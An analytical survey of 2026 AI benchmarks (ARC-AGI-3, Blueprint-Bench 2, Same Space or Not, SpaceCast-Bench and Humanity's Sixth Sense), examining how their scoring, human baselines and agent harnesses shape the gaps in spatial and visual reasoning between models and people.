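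People are still much cheaper than models. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while a human tester cost $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. It isn't fair to compare that figure with the price of a model run, which covers more than electricity.

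Runs that cost more don't always score higher here. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the most reasoning and 35.2% for $49,791 with the least. The extra reasoning probably lowered the total cost by saving moves, each of which requires another request to the model.

All these scores come from the 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation keeps for testing models through the companies' own interfaces. Another 55 are reserved for the competition, which Tufa Labs won in 2026 with 72.56%. Outside researchers usually have only the 25 public games. *Schema* (2026), for example, used them to test a system that writes programs to model a game's rules. Scores on the public games mean much less because those games are easier and harness designers can study them. The foundation released software that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

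Agent systems have also reached that score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with 100% on the public games at a cost of $2,986, and NVIDIA (2026) says its system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Such results show that good software can help a model a great deal, but not how the same system would do on games its designers had never seen.

### Reading numbers instead of seeing pictures

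A person looks at an ARC grid as a picture, but a model usually gets it as text. The new grid in the invented puzzle above becomes

1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0.

A person sees at once that the third column has the most blocks. In the text, those blocks are the 3rd, 7th and 15th numbers, and the model has to work out that they belong together. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a cell and the one directly below it are 64 numbers apart. Most people would find the games far harder if they got 4,096 numbers after every move. A model could therefore score low because it had trouble reconstructing the layout, even if it would have understood the rule.

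Numbers also give models an advantage, because the models get the exact position of everything and never have to tell similar colors apart or judge where an object's edge is. So a high score isn't evidence of good vision either.

The designers reply that they want to test reasoning, not perception, and that the input format doesn't hold models back. Their evidence comes from a harness built at Duke University. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, so it evidently could solve the game from numbers.

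But the Duke harness also lets the model write Python code to search and transform its record of earlier frames. A program can find every red cell or list what changed after a move, which is part of what a person does by looking. The result shows that the numbers contain enough information, but not that Claude could perceive the layout unaided. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness, which fits either explanation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* takes the opposite position in its subtitle, that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3.

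GPT-6 Astra's results give the designers better support. The provider adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9% by changing what the model remembers, without changing the games. A better memory probably wouldn't have brought the model to nearly 100% if it had been unable to make out the grids, so the format wasn't the main obstacle, at least for this model. It may have been for the earlier models that scored below 1%.

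GPT-6 Astra's notes on the standard harness suggest that it worked more by keeping written records than by looking at the picture. It wrote down positions as coordinates and planned its moves in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". This method works well when every cell has an exact value, but a photograph of a cluttered room doesn't provide coordinates to write down.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of the format would be to give one model the same games both as numbers and as pictures. Some entries use images or something like them, but they change other things too. The winner of the 2025 preview competition ran the frames through a small image-recognition network and scored 12.58%, mostly by learning which actions would change something on the screen. Tycho uses a model that can take images, but it can also have a program written to simulate the game.

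Results on other puzzles are mixed. Text helped Gemini 3 Pro a great deal in *Knowing Is Not Seeing*, but exact coordinates barely helped the Claude models on DominoBench. The effect of format seems to depend on the task and the model, so a score on text grids can't replace a score on images.

### What a new version can and can't restore

Replacing a beaten test brings back the gap between people and models, but the results no longer form one series because scores on the old test can't be converted into scores on the new one. For example, going from 95% on ARC-AGI-2 to 60% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that a model has become worse.

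How long the new gap lasts depends partly on whether developers can prepare for the tasks. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept most of the games private, with 25 public games and 110 private ones that deliberately work differently. This makes it harder to train for particular games, but general-purpose models still reached the top within six months.

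A test that no longer separates the best models can still separate the others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3 in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55% on the same tests in November. For models like these, a high score on static puzzles is weak evidence that they can play an unfamiliar game, though a less helpful harness may account for some of the difference.

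The foundation concedes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and says that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model is AGI. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can create new ideas. Keeping such a test easy for people will be difficult, because most people can't come up with a new idea on demand.

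## Floor plans, room views and moved objects: three spatial tests of 2026

ARC-AGI gives a model the exact position of everything as numbers. Three other tests from 2026 use pictures of rooms, so the model has to work out the positions itself. In Blueprint-Bench 2, it draws an apartment's floor plan from photographs. In Same Space or Not, it picks the one view of a room that contradicts three others, and in SpaceCast-Bench, it works out what would follow if someone moved an object. By late October 2026, a model had tied the human score on Blueprint-Bench 2. On the other two tests, models were far behind people when the results came out.

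### From photographs to a floor plan

Petersson, Backlund and colleagues (2025) designed *Blueprint-Bench* to find a weakness like the one ARC had exposed, but with ordinary photographs instead of unfamiliar grids. For each of 50 apartments, a model gets about 20 interior photographs and draws the floor plan, with black lines for walls, green lines for doors and a red dot in every room. The baseline is a kind of blind control, for which models drew typical floor plans without any photographs. GPT-5 and three other models beat this baseline, but most 2025 models didn't.

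Andon Labs' second version, *Blueprint-Bench 2*, came out in May 2026 and tests only agents, which can go back to the photographs and correct their drawings. Each agent also keeps a notepad from one apartment to the next.

The strict drawing rules allow ordinary software to score the plans, with no language model as judge. It finds the rooms, measures their areas and lists which ones share a door. The score combines six comparisons with the real plan:

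| What the software compares | Weight |
|---|---|
| Which rooms connect to which | 50% |
| How many doors each room has | 20% |
| Share of all possible connections that exist | 10% |
| Number of rooms | 10% |
| Number of doors | 5% |
| Direction of the doors | 5% |

The first comparison measures overlap by dividing the number of connections that appear in both plans by the number that appear in at least one. The original software matches rooms between the two plans by numbering the rooms in each plan by size, with 1 for the largest.

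Suppose an apartment has a living room (1) that opens onto a bedroom (2) and a bathroom (3). The real connections are 1–2 and 1–3. If a model draws the bathroom opening off the bedroom instead, its connections are 1–2 and 2–3. The two plans contain three different connections between them and share one, so the overlap is 1/3.

A model might instead get every door right but draw the bedroom slightly larger than the living room. The bedroom then becomes room 1 and the living room becomes room 2, so the software again reads the connections as 1–2 and 2–3. The overlap is again 1/3, so the model loses a third of the total score, and it loses more points because rooms 1 and 2 now have the wrong number of doors. The two plans score the same, although only this one would get someone to the bathroom.

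Petersson and colleagues acknowledge this double penalty. They had first tried using language models to read the plans and label the rooms by type, but the models kept reporting doors between rooms that only shared a wall.

The second version's score ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirror image of the correct plan would get full marks. That's reasonable for testing whether a model knows which rooms connect, but a robot that followed the mirrored plan would turn left where it should turn right.

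### What the tie with people means

Andon Labs rescales the scores so that the baseline is 0 and a perfect plan is 1. Anything below the baseline also counts as 0, according to *Blueprint-Bench 2*, Epoch AI's summary of the test. GPT-5.5 had the best score at launch, 0.362. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, equal to the human score.

A score of 0.586 is still a long way from 1, so the task isn't solved. The human score is also imprecise because it comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments, and those 12 may be easier or harder than the rest.

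The human score is probably low because of how the software numbers the rooms. In the original study it numbered them by size, and the human floor plans had all the connections right but lost points for ranking the rooms' sizes wrongly. That baseline also covered 12 apartments, so the second version may well use the same drawings. If it does, and if the software still numbers rooms by size, the person got all the connections right, and those matter most for finding one's way around. Gemini could have reached the same total with better size rankings and more doors in the wrong place. Comparing the connections without the size ranks would show whether it did.

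The notepad also makes the tie harder to interpret. According to Andon Labs, the best models use it to learn typical layouts. People have such knowledge too, but a model that knows where bathrooms usually are can use it to guess where a door goes. The baseline should subtract such guesses, but a current model with a notepad may guess better than the models used for the original baseline. Running Gemini 4 Carbon without the photographs would show how much of its score comes from guessing.

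### Which view doesn't belong?

Unlike a floor plan, which can be partly right, an answer in *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gets no partial credit. Each of the test's 1,000 items has four computer-generated views of a room from different positions. Three show the same room, and the fourth shows it after one change. The model has to pick the odd one out, and guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

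Four views let the model check which version of the room the other views support. With only two, either could be the wrong one if they contradicted each other. In one item, views B and D show a basketball and views A and C don't. A is the answer because it shows the spot where the ball should be, with no ball on it. C is a distractor, an unchanged view that looks suspicious only because that spot is out of view.

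Ten adults who had no part in the design answered 100 items each and got 83.3% right. The best of six models, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 39.7%.

| Change to the room | Items | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Best of the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places | 101 | 97.0% | 92.1% | 58.4% |
| An object changes its color, shape or identity | 101 | 97.0% | 83.2% | 56.4% |
| The room is mirrored | 101 | 95.0% | 64.4% | 24.8% |
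| An object disappears | 101 | 98.0% | 61.4% | 42.6% |
| An object moves | 250 | 71.6% | 27.2% | 16.0% |
| An object rotates | 346 | 76.0% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 83.3% | 39.7% | 24.2% |

About four fifths of the gap between people and GPT-6 Astra Pro comes from the items with a moved or rotated object. People find these harder too, and miss about one in four. On items with a swapped object, the model scores only five points below people.

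The models' scores for rotated objects are far below the 25% chance level, so they can't have been guessing. The distractors are probably leading them to the wrong view. In a study of 100 items during development, the models' errors were spread fairly evenly over the three unchanged views. After the researchers added distractors, the models chose them far more often than the other unchanged views. When Cao and colleagues replaced the distractor with a clear frontal view, GPT-6 Astra Pro got every item with a swapped or missing object right, and its score for moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%.

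So GPT-6 Astra Pro can usually spot a plainly visible change, but it has much more trouble telling a change in the room from a change in the camera's position. By including the distractors, the researchers designed the test around a known weakness of models, although they fixed the 1,000 items before running the models on them.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the models' explanations supported their answers. GPT-6 Astra Pro picked the right view and gave valid evidence for it on 34.9% of items. Across all six models, 404 of the 1,368 correct choices lacked valid evidence because the explanation was too vague or described a change that hadn't happened. The human participants only had to choose a view, so their 83.3% is comparable with GPT-6 Astra Pro's 39.7% but not with its 34.9%.

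### What advice, camera data and training changed

The researchers then tried to help GPT-6 Astra Pro on 100 of the items.

| What the model received | Right view | Right view with valid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 24% | 12% |
| Advice on comparing views | 40% | 23% |
| The advice, plus an instruction to describe the room in 3D first | 37% | 29% |
| A list of the six kinds of change | 44% | 32% |
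| The advice and the list | 48% | 34% |
| Tools for building a rough 3D model of the room | 47% | 34% |
| The advice and each camera's exact position, direction and lens | 61% | 48% |

The first row probably makes the improvements look larger than they were. Cao and colleagues chose the 100 items partly by how the model had done on them. It had got 76 wrong, and they reused its answers instead of running the original prompt again. Because answers vary between runs, a second run with the same prompt would probably have scored somewhat above 24%. Comparing the new runs with one another is safer.

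The camera data helped most in that comparison. Adding it to the advice raised the score from 40% to 61%, and from 4 to 14 out of 20 on items with a moved object. Much of the difficulty with those items therefore seems to be working out where each picture was taken from. The camera data helped less with rotated objects, where the model still got only 7 of 18 right.

Building a 3D model of the room did no better than the advice and the list, even though that run used GPT-6 Astra's highest reasoning setting. It worked fairly well for missing and altered objects but got only 3 of 20 moved objects and 3 of 18 rotated ones. A reconstruction from four pictures may be too rough to show that a chair has turned by 45 degrees.

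Training greatly improved the score of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scored 21.9% on 201 items before training. After training on 700 items from other rooms, it scored 33.3% if the training data contained only the correct answers, and 41.8% if the data also included explanations of what had changed and which views proved it. The higher score was level with GPT-6 Astra Pro's on the full set.

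It probably didn't learn the task as well as that suggests. A model that only learned to rule out the distractor and guessed among the other three views would get a third of such items right, which is the score after training on answers alone. Always choosing view B would have scored 29.4% on these 201 items. Cao and colleagues therefore also showed the trained models each item with the views in four different orders. The model trained with explanations averaged 38.9% but got only 11.9% of the items right in all four orders, so its answers to most items depended partly on the order of the views.

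The explanations seem to have helped mainly with rotated objects, where the score was 58.2% with them and 32.8% without. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 7.2% on the full set of rotated-object items. The 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have better general spatial abilities than GPT-6 Astra Pro, so it probably learned something specific to these items. That could be a real method for judging orientation, or a regularity in how the items were made. Testing the model on items from a different generator would help to tell which.

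### If someone moved the table

Same Space or Not shows a room before and after a change. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows only the room before the change and describes the change in words. Its 3,862 questions use photographs from 3D scans of 182 real indoor scenes. Software can move an object in the 3D data and calculate the correct answer. The software doesn't simulate friction or collisions, so the test covers geometry but not physics.

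The questions come at three levels. At the first level, nothing changes, and the model might have to say how far apart two objects are. At the second, someone moves or removes one object. At the third, the whole room turns around the camera. For most questions, no single photograph shows all the objects involved, so the model has to connect several views.

Suppose a computer mouse is on a table, 60 cm to the left of a bottle on a shelf. If someone moves the table 1 m to the right, the mouse goes with it and ends up 40 cm to the right of the bottle. If the mouse had started 2 m to the left, it would still be on the left. To work out which side the mouse ends up on, a model has to know roughly how far apart the objects are and account for the mouse moving with the table. In the failures that Li and colleagues describe, models often treat the mouse as if it had stayed in place.

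Turning the whole room needs less information, although it sounds harder. If the room turns 90 degrees clockwise, seen from above, anything that was to the right of the bottle ends up on the side nearer the camera, however far it is from the bottle. A model needs only the original direction, which it can turn by the same angle.

This may explain an odd feature of the results:

| | Nothing changes | One object moves or disappears | The room turns | All 16 question types |
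|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.1% | 45.3% | 69.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.8% | 43.2% | 66.6% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.9% | 33.7% | 22.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 76.7% | 54.0% | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Random answers | 23.8% | 27.0% | 27.4% | 25.9% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest of the 21 models. Twelve volunteers averaged 87.2%. Gemini did about as well when the room turned as when nothing changed, but its score dropped by more than 20 points when one object moved. Six models trained specifically for spatial tasks scored 25.7% to 29.1%, hardly better than guessing.

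Li and colleagues also gave some of the models the 3D data as text, which raised scores by an average of 30.7 percentage points for the proprietary models and 10.9 for the general-purpose open models. Generated pictures of the room after the change helped much less, partly because many of the pictures had errors such as missing or deformed objects. As with the camera data in Same Space or Not, the strong models did much better once they no longer had to work out positions from pictures. This fits the idea that locating things is their main problem, but the text also turns much of the task into arithmetic, which these models are good at.

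Removing the extra views that link one part of a room to another lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on questions about compass directions and by less than 2 points on the other direction questions. These views therefore mattered less than Li and colleagues suggest by calling them critical.

Training raised the score of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with only about 4 billion parameters, from 34.0% to 65.7%, higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The training questions came from the same generator but used other scenes. Some of the improvement may come from learning what the questions mean. When the model had to imagine being one object, facing another, and say where a third would be, its score rose from 6.0%, far below chance, to 88.8%. The low initial score suggests a consistent misreading, such as answering from the camera's point of view, which training can correct without improving the model's general understanding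 of space. On parts of six other benchmarks, including CLEVRER, its average rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%.

### Why only one gap has closed

Andon Labs updates the Blueprint-Bench 2 leaderboard when new models come out, while the other two tests each have a single set of results. SpaceCast-Bench's results don't include any GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

| | Blueprint-Bench 2 | Same Space or Not | SpaceCast-Bench |
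|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.271 | | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.336 | 20.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.336 | 24.2% (Pro version) | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.386 | 19.3% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 | 39.7% (Pro version) | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 | | |
| People | 0.586 | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| Baseline or chance level | 0 | 25% | 25.9% |

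Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model on SpaceCast-Bench, scores only 0.336 on the floor plans. That gap would also still look wide if nobody had tested a newer model on the benchmark. On Same Space or Not, OpenAI's models improved from 24.2% to 39.7% from one generation to the next, so the gap there may already be shrinking.

At launch, the best score was already 62% of the way from the baseline to the human score on the floor plans, compared with 52% on SpaceCast-Bench and 25% on Same Space or Not. By this measure, models aren't much further from matching people on SpaceCast-Bench than they were on Blueprint-Bench 2 in May, but they are much further on Same Space or Not. The human score is also lower on the floor plans, probably because of how the software numbers rooms. If people had scored 0.9 there, Gemini 4 Carbon would still be well behind them.

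The floor-plan test also has easier working conditions. An agent can look at the photographs again, check its drawing and fix a missing wall, and it gets credit for each correct part. On the other two tests, a model normally gives one answer without tools, and the SpaceCast-Bench prompt asks for brief reasoning. Li and colleagues found that asking for it didn't consistently help, but longer reasoning might, as it did for GPT-5.4 on the billiards test.

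Models may therefore have improved on floor plans partly because they got better at working as agents. Gemini 3 Flash came second of 21 models on SpaceCast-Bench but scored no better than the baseline on the floor plans. It may have understood the apartments poorly, or it may have drawn plans that the software couldn't read, as some image generators did in the original study. Andon Labs could separate these explanations by asking the same models simple questions about which rooms connect, without requiring a drawing.

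## Inferring what a scene does not show: Humanity's Sixth Sense

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, and Elorian, a startup that builds visual reasoning models, released Humanity's Sixth Sense in October 2026. Its researchers ran the same models on the same questions with and without agent software, a comparison the floor-plan test lacks. They also varied the number of frames, the amount of reasoning and the model that graded the answers, which makes this the best documented of the tests.

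The test has 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about silent video clips. They fall into four domains: what happened before or will happen next, how things fit together in space, what people intend or expect of one another, and what follows from a pattern or a change. One question is whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor, and another is who will be served next at an ice-cream stand.

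### How 3,466 drafts became 522 questions

Each question had to meet three rules: a close-up must not reveal the answer, answering must not require calculation or specialist knowledge, and all the reviewers must agree on the answer. The first rule sets the test apart from BabyVision, which asks about things in plain view.

Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric listing the required points. In each of three rounds of review, a reviewer could pass a question, drop it or return it to its author, and returned questions started again from the first round. The first round left 1,164 questions, the second 559 and the third 522. According to Guo and colleagues, the first round removed so many questions mainly because their answers were already visible or people could reasonably disagree about them.

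Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes some borderline sample questions. One shows a 1920s aircraft engine and asks whether the cage around the shaft would spin with it. It would not, because bolts hold the cage to the engine casing, but a mechanic would surely see that more easily than most people. Another asks whether the actors in white costumes are touching any of the others, which seems to be a matter of looking closely.

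### A letter falls off a storefront

Several questions are about physical outcomes. In one video, someone switches a railway track by hand, and the model has to say what happens as a result. Another question uses a still photograph of a storefront with a "WAL-MART" sign, and the model has to say whether the letter T would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down.

To tell whether the T would hit the stop sign if it fell, a viewer has to find both in the picture and judge how far each is from the camera. A letter on a storefront falls along the wall, while a stop sign normally stands on a post some way in front of it. The T would miss, even if the two line up in the photograph. GPT-6 Astra answered that the T was vertically aligned with the stop sign and would hit it, mistaking their positions in the picture for their positions in the street.

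The question fits the rules well. Enlarging the T or the stop sign wouldn't reveal the distance between them, and the only physics needed is that things fall down. But the question has only two possible answers, which makes it easy to guess.

### People and models

The table shows the share of correct answers for people and the four best models in the original results. The models' overall scores have margins of error of about four points.

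| | All | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.3% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 47.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra without the image or video | 6.6% | 2.4% | 11.7% |

Of the 25 models, 23 did worse on videos than on images, and the average difference was 7.3 points. Social questions make up 35% of the video questions but only 10% of the image questions, and they are the hardest for most models, averaging 24.4% against 34.1% for other questions. This difference in subject matter could account for up to 2.5 of the 7.3 points.

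Few of the questions are easy for models. For 503 of the 522 questions, at least five of the 24 models in the error analysis failed on their first attempt. Guo and colleagues describe no step that removed questions because a model could answer them, so the difficulty seems to come from the rules and from what the annotators chose to write.

### Answering without the picture

The last row of the table is the blind control, in which the questions were asked without the video. Only four questions were answered correctly on all three blind attempts, and 67 at least once. Guo and colleagues found that these successes were concentrated on questions with two possible answers. Without the video, GPT-6 Astra correctly said that a hockey puck had passed on a player's left side, but with the video it got that question wrong all three times.

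The 6.6% probably understates what guessing could achieve, because the prompt for the blind run told the model not to guess and to say when it lacked information. If a third of the questions had two possible answers, a model that guessed on those would score about 17%. Guo and colleagues don't report the actual share. Elorian claims that a model can't pass by guessing because an answer must meet every point on the rubric, but 71.5% of the rubrics have only one point.

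Still, even 17% would be far below 53.6%, so GPT-6 Astra must be getting most of its correct answers from the images and videos.

### More frames

The researchers ran four models on the 234 videos with different caps on the number of frames.

| Maximum number of frames | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8% | 41.9% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3% | 32.1% | 32.5% | 37.2% | 36.3% |
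| GPT-6 Sol | 23.1% | 27.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.8% | 19.7% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 27.4% |

GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points when given 500 frames instead of 10. The other three models gained 6 to 9 points, which is within the margin of error for so few videos. Perhaps more surprisingly, GPT-6 Astra reached about two thirds of its best score with ten frames, which is roughly one every eight seconds for a clip of median length. Many of the video questions evidently don't depend on a brief moment.

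The experiment provides little evidence about the questions that do. At two frames per second, a clip of 100 seconds or less gave the same frames whether the cap was 200 or 500. More than half of the clips are that short, so for them the last column of the table repeats the one before it. Nobody tested whether four or eight frames per second would have helped.

Missing frames can't be the main reason for the gap between models and people, though, because the gap is nearly as large on still images. GPT-6 Astra is 41 points behind people on videos and 38.5 points behind on images.

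### Changing the judge

Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers in the main results. It might favor other Claude models or misread the rubrics, so Guo and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash grade five of the models again.

All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. GPT-5.6 Terra was slightly stricter, by 2.4 points on average, and no model's score varied by more than 3.6 points from one judge to another. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on more than 96% of the answers. Two judges who both pass about 37% of answers would agree on 53% of them by chance, so a common measure called Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement beyond that:

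κ = (0.965 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.93.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers also checked whether the judges favored themselves, after subtracting each judge's general leniency. Claude Opus 5 gave itself 0.4 points less than expected and Claude Fable 5 gave itself 1.1 points more, but both differences were too small to matter.

The choice of judge therefore makes almost no difference to a gap of 40 points. But all three judges used the same reference answers, and none saw the pictures. If a reference answer is wrong, all three will mark a correct answer wrong.

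### Longer reasoning

The researchers also varied how long three of the models reasoned before they answered. Averaging the published results over all the questions gives the following scores:

| | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 40% |

These scores come from a single attempt per question, and GPT-6 Astra's 50% is below its 53.6% in the main results. Guo and colleagues conclude that performance does not depend mainly on explicit deliberation, noting that scores in some categories fell as reasoning increased. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on questions about past events dropped 14 points when its reasoning setting went up one level.

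That drop is weak evidence, because the category has only 50 questions and a 14-point drop is a difference of seven. With three models, eleven categories and several settings, a few drops of this size would be likely even if reasoning always helped a little. The overall scores suggest that longer reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra. The three models scored about the same at their lowest settings, so most of its lead over the other two came from reasoning longer. This comparison is rough because the companies' settings aren't equivalent.

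A model can also use many more reasoning tokens and score only slightly higher. In the main results, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged about 10,400 reasoning tokens per question and scored less than two points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which used about 1,900.

### Letting the model crop, zoom and re-sample

The researchers ran four models inside agent harnesses on 388 of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are mainly programming tools, but a model can use them to enlarge part of a photograph or extract more frames from a clip.

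| Harness and model | One call | As an agent | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 51.3% | 72 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 57.7% | 57 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 35.8% | 18 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 54.4% | 59.3% | 14 |

All four improved, the two Claude models by a great deal. Guo and colleagues describe the gap as "resistant to both agentic augmentation and standard compute scaling", which is hard to reconcile with Claude Opus 5 closing about a third of its distance to the human score. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 59.3%, and the shortest runs. It used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question in Codex, while the Claude models used more than 42,000 in Claude Code. Nobody ran GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code, so it is unclear whether the harness or the model explains the difference.

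More steps don't always help. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% and 59%).

Claude Opus 5 answered one question correctly as an agent, able to re-examine parts of the video, but not in single calls. The task was to say which team probably won a rugby match, given a 30-second clip of the end. In single calls, the model chose the wrong team on all three attempts, partly because it mistook a kneeling player in white for a defeated one. As an agent, it viewed the seconds after the final whistle at one, two and then eight frames per second, enlarged a small group of players, and correctly chose the team in white. It may have succeeded because it used a higher frame rate than the standard two per second.

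Claude Opus 5 did worse as an agent than without tools on a question about a lightbulb. The bulb hangs above a bald man with red glasses, and the question is where it would land if it fell. The correct answer is behind him, and one clue is that the bulb doesn't light his face. Without tools, the model got this right three times. As an agent, it located the bulb's center to a fraction of a pixel, drew a line straight down and saw that it crossed the man's head. It noted that a bulb half a meter behind him would miss, but then misread the lighting and answered that the bulb would hit his head.

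Across the four pairs, agents reduced the total number of failures from 944 to 759, and most kinds of error became 19% to 37% less common. Errors like those with the T and the lightbulb, where a model assumes that two things that overlap in the picture are also in line in space, barely changed, going from 102 to 101. The agents corrected about a quarter of the original cases but made roughly as many new errors of this kind. The lack of improvement makes sense, because enlarging a photograph only gives more detail of the same flat view.

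The improvement elsewhere raises a question about the rule that a close-up must not give the answer away. Claude Opus 5 gained 24 points and Claude Fable 5.1 gained 15 on still images, where there are no extra frames to extract. Zooming in shouldn't help much if the rule always held. Longer reasoning probably contributed to the gains, but a closer look likely settles a good share of these questions for a model, even if a person doesn't need one.

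### What the models get wrong

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong first attempts by cause. They attributed 53% to errors in perception, such as misjudging a size or which way someone faces, 41% to errors in inferring what the scene only implies, and 5% to drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts. Perception accounted for two thirds of the errors on images. On videos, the most common single problem was missing the decisive cue, which accounted for 28% of errors.

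The 5% is probably too low. Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes using only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It didn't get the picture or the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's models typically answer in about 40 tokens. In another question, GPT-6 Astra said that a fish would swim into a rock when it was heading for the sand. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread the fish's direction or saw it correctly and extended the path badly.

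This also affects the finding that models tend to fail for the same reason. On a typical question, 80% of the failures had the same label. But the labeler was given the same question and reference answer each time, and may have inferred the likely cause from those.

The line between perception and inference is also a matter of choice. The category "missed the decisive cue" accounts for 21% of all errors and counts as inference, although a model that misses a cue may not have seen it. Counting it as perception would raise perception's share to about 75%. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind test of elementary text and image questions, attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception and found that extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. The two studies use different categories, but both suggest that many errors start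 with misreading the picture.

### Is the gap closing?

Guo and colleagues write that current ways of scaling have brought limited progress on intuitive visual reasoning. Elorian has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In an August podcast interview, Lorica's *Reasoning Doesn't Start With Language* (2026), Elorian's chief executive, Andrew Dai, discussed why simply scaling up language-centered models may not solve the problem and how the company builds specialized models instead.

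The researchers' experiments bear on one kind of scaling, which is letting an existing model work longer. They didn't train models of different sizes. Their main results do, however, include successive versions from the same product lines:

| Product line | Scores, from oldest to newest version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.8, 5, 5.5) | 23.5%, 30.5%, 44.6% | +21.1 |
| GPT Sol (5.6, 6, 6.1) | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% | +16.6 |
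| Muse Spark (1.2, 1.3) | 24.5%, 37.4% | +12.9 |
| Gemini Flash (3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8) | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% | +9.0 |
| Claude Fable (5, 5.1) | 34.5%, 40.8% | +6.3 |
| GPT Luna (5.6, 6) | 21.6%, 21.0% | −0.6 |

Five of the six lines improved, some by far more than the margin of error. Progress was also fast. GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading OpenAI model in July 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, as Willison noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, which closed more than a third of the gap with human performance. The two models belong to different product lines, so they aren't directly comparable, but the Sol line alone closed about a quarter of that gap.

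The improvement could have come from larger models, better training data or new training methods, and the results don't show which. Only larger models would count as scaling in the narrow sense. The ability has improved, though, contrary to the impression that it had not changed while models got better at other things.

The top score has risen only slightly since then. Google's Gemini 4 Argon now leads the leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, with 55.4%. Its 1.8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error. Google's best model in the original results, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 41.6%, though Flash and Argon are different model lines.

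### What unanimous agreement does to the human score

The published figures imply that each of the 522 questions got a single human answer, with 486 right and 36 wrong. The human score of 93.1% is therefore the accuracy of individuals, unlike the human score in IntPhys 2, which is based on majority verdicts. The margin of error is only about two points.

But requiring unanimous agreement raises this number. Suppose half of the draft questions are clear, so that 95% of people would accept the author's answer, and half are doubtful, so that only 60% would. If three reviewers judge independently, a clear question passes with probability 0.95³ ≈ 86% and a doubtful one with probability 0.60³ ≈ 22%. A new person would answer 77.5% of all the drafts correctly, but 88% of those that pass. The score rises only because the review removes most of the doubtful questions.

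Removing ambiguous questions is good practice, and it probably helps the models too, since they would also lose points on them. But the human score describes how people do on questions selected for agreement, and they may do considerably worse at inferring hidden things in everyday scenes. Guo and colleagues also don't say whether the twenty people who took the test had written or reviewed any of the questions. If they had, they would have known what kind of answer was expected.

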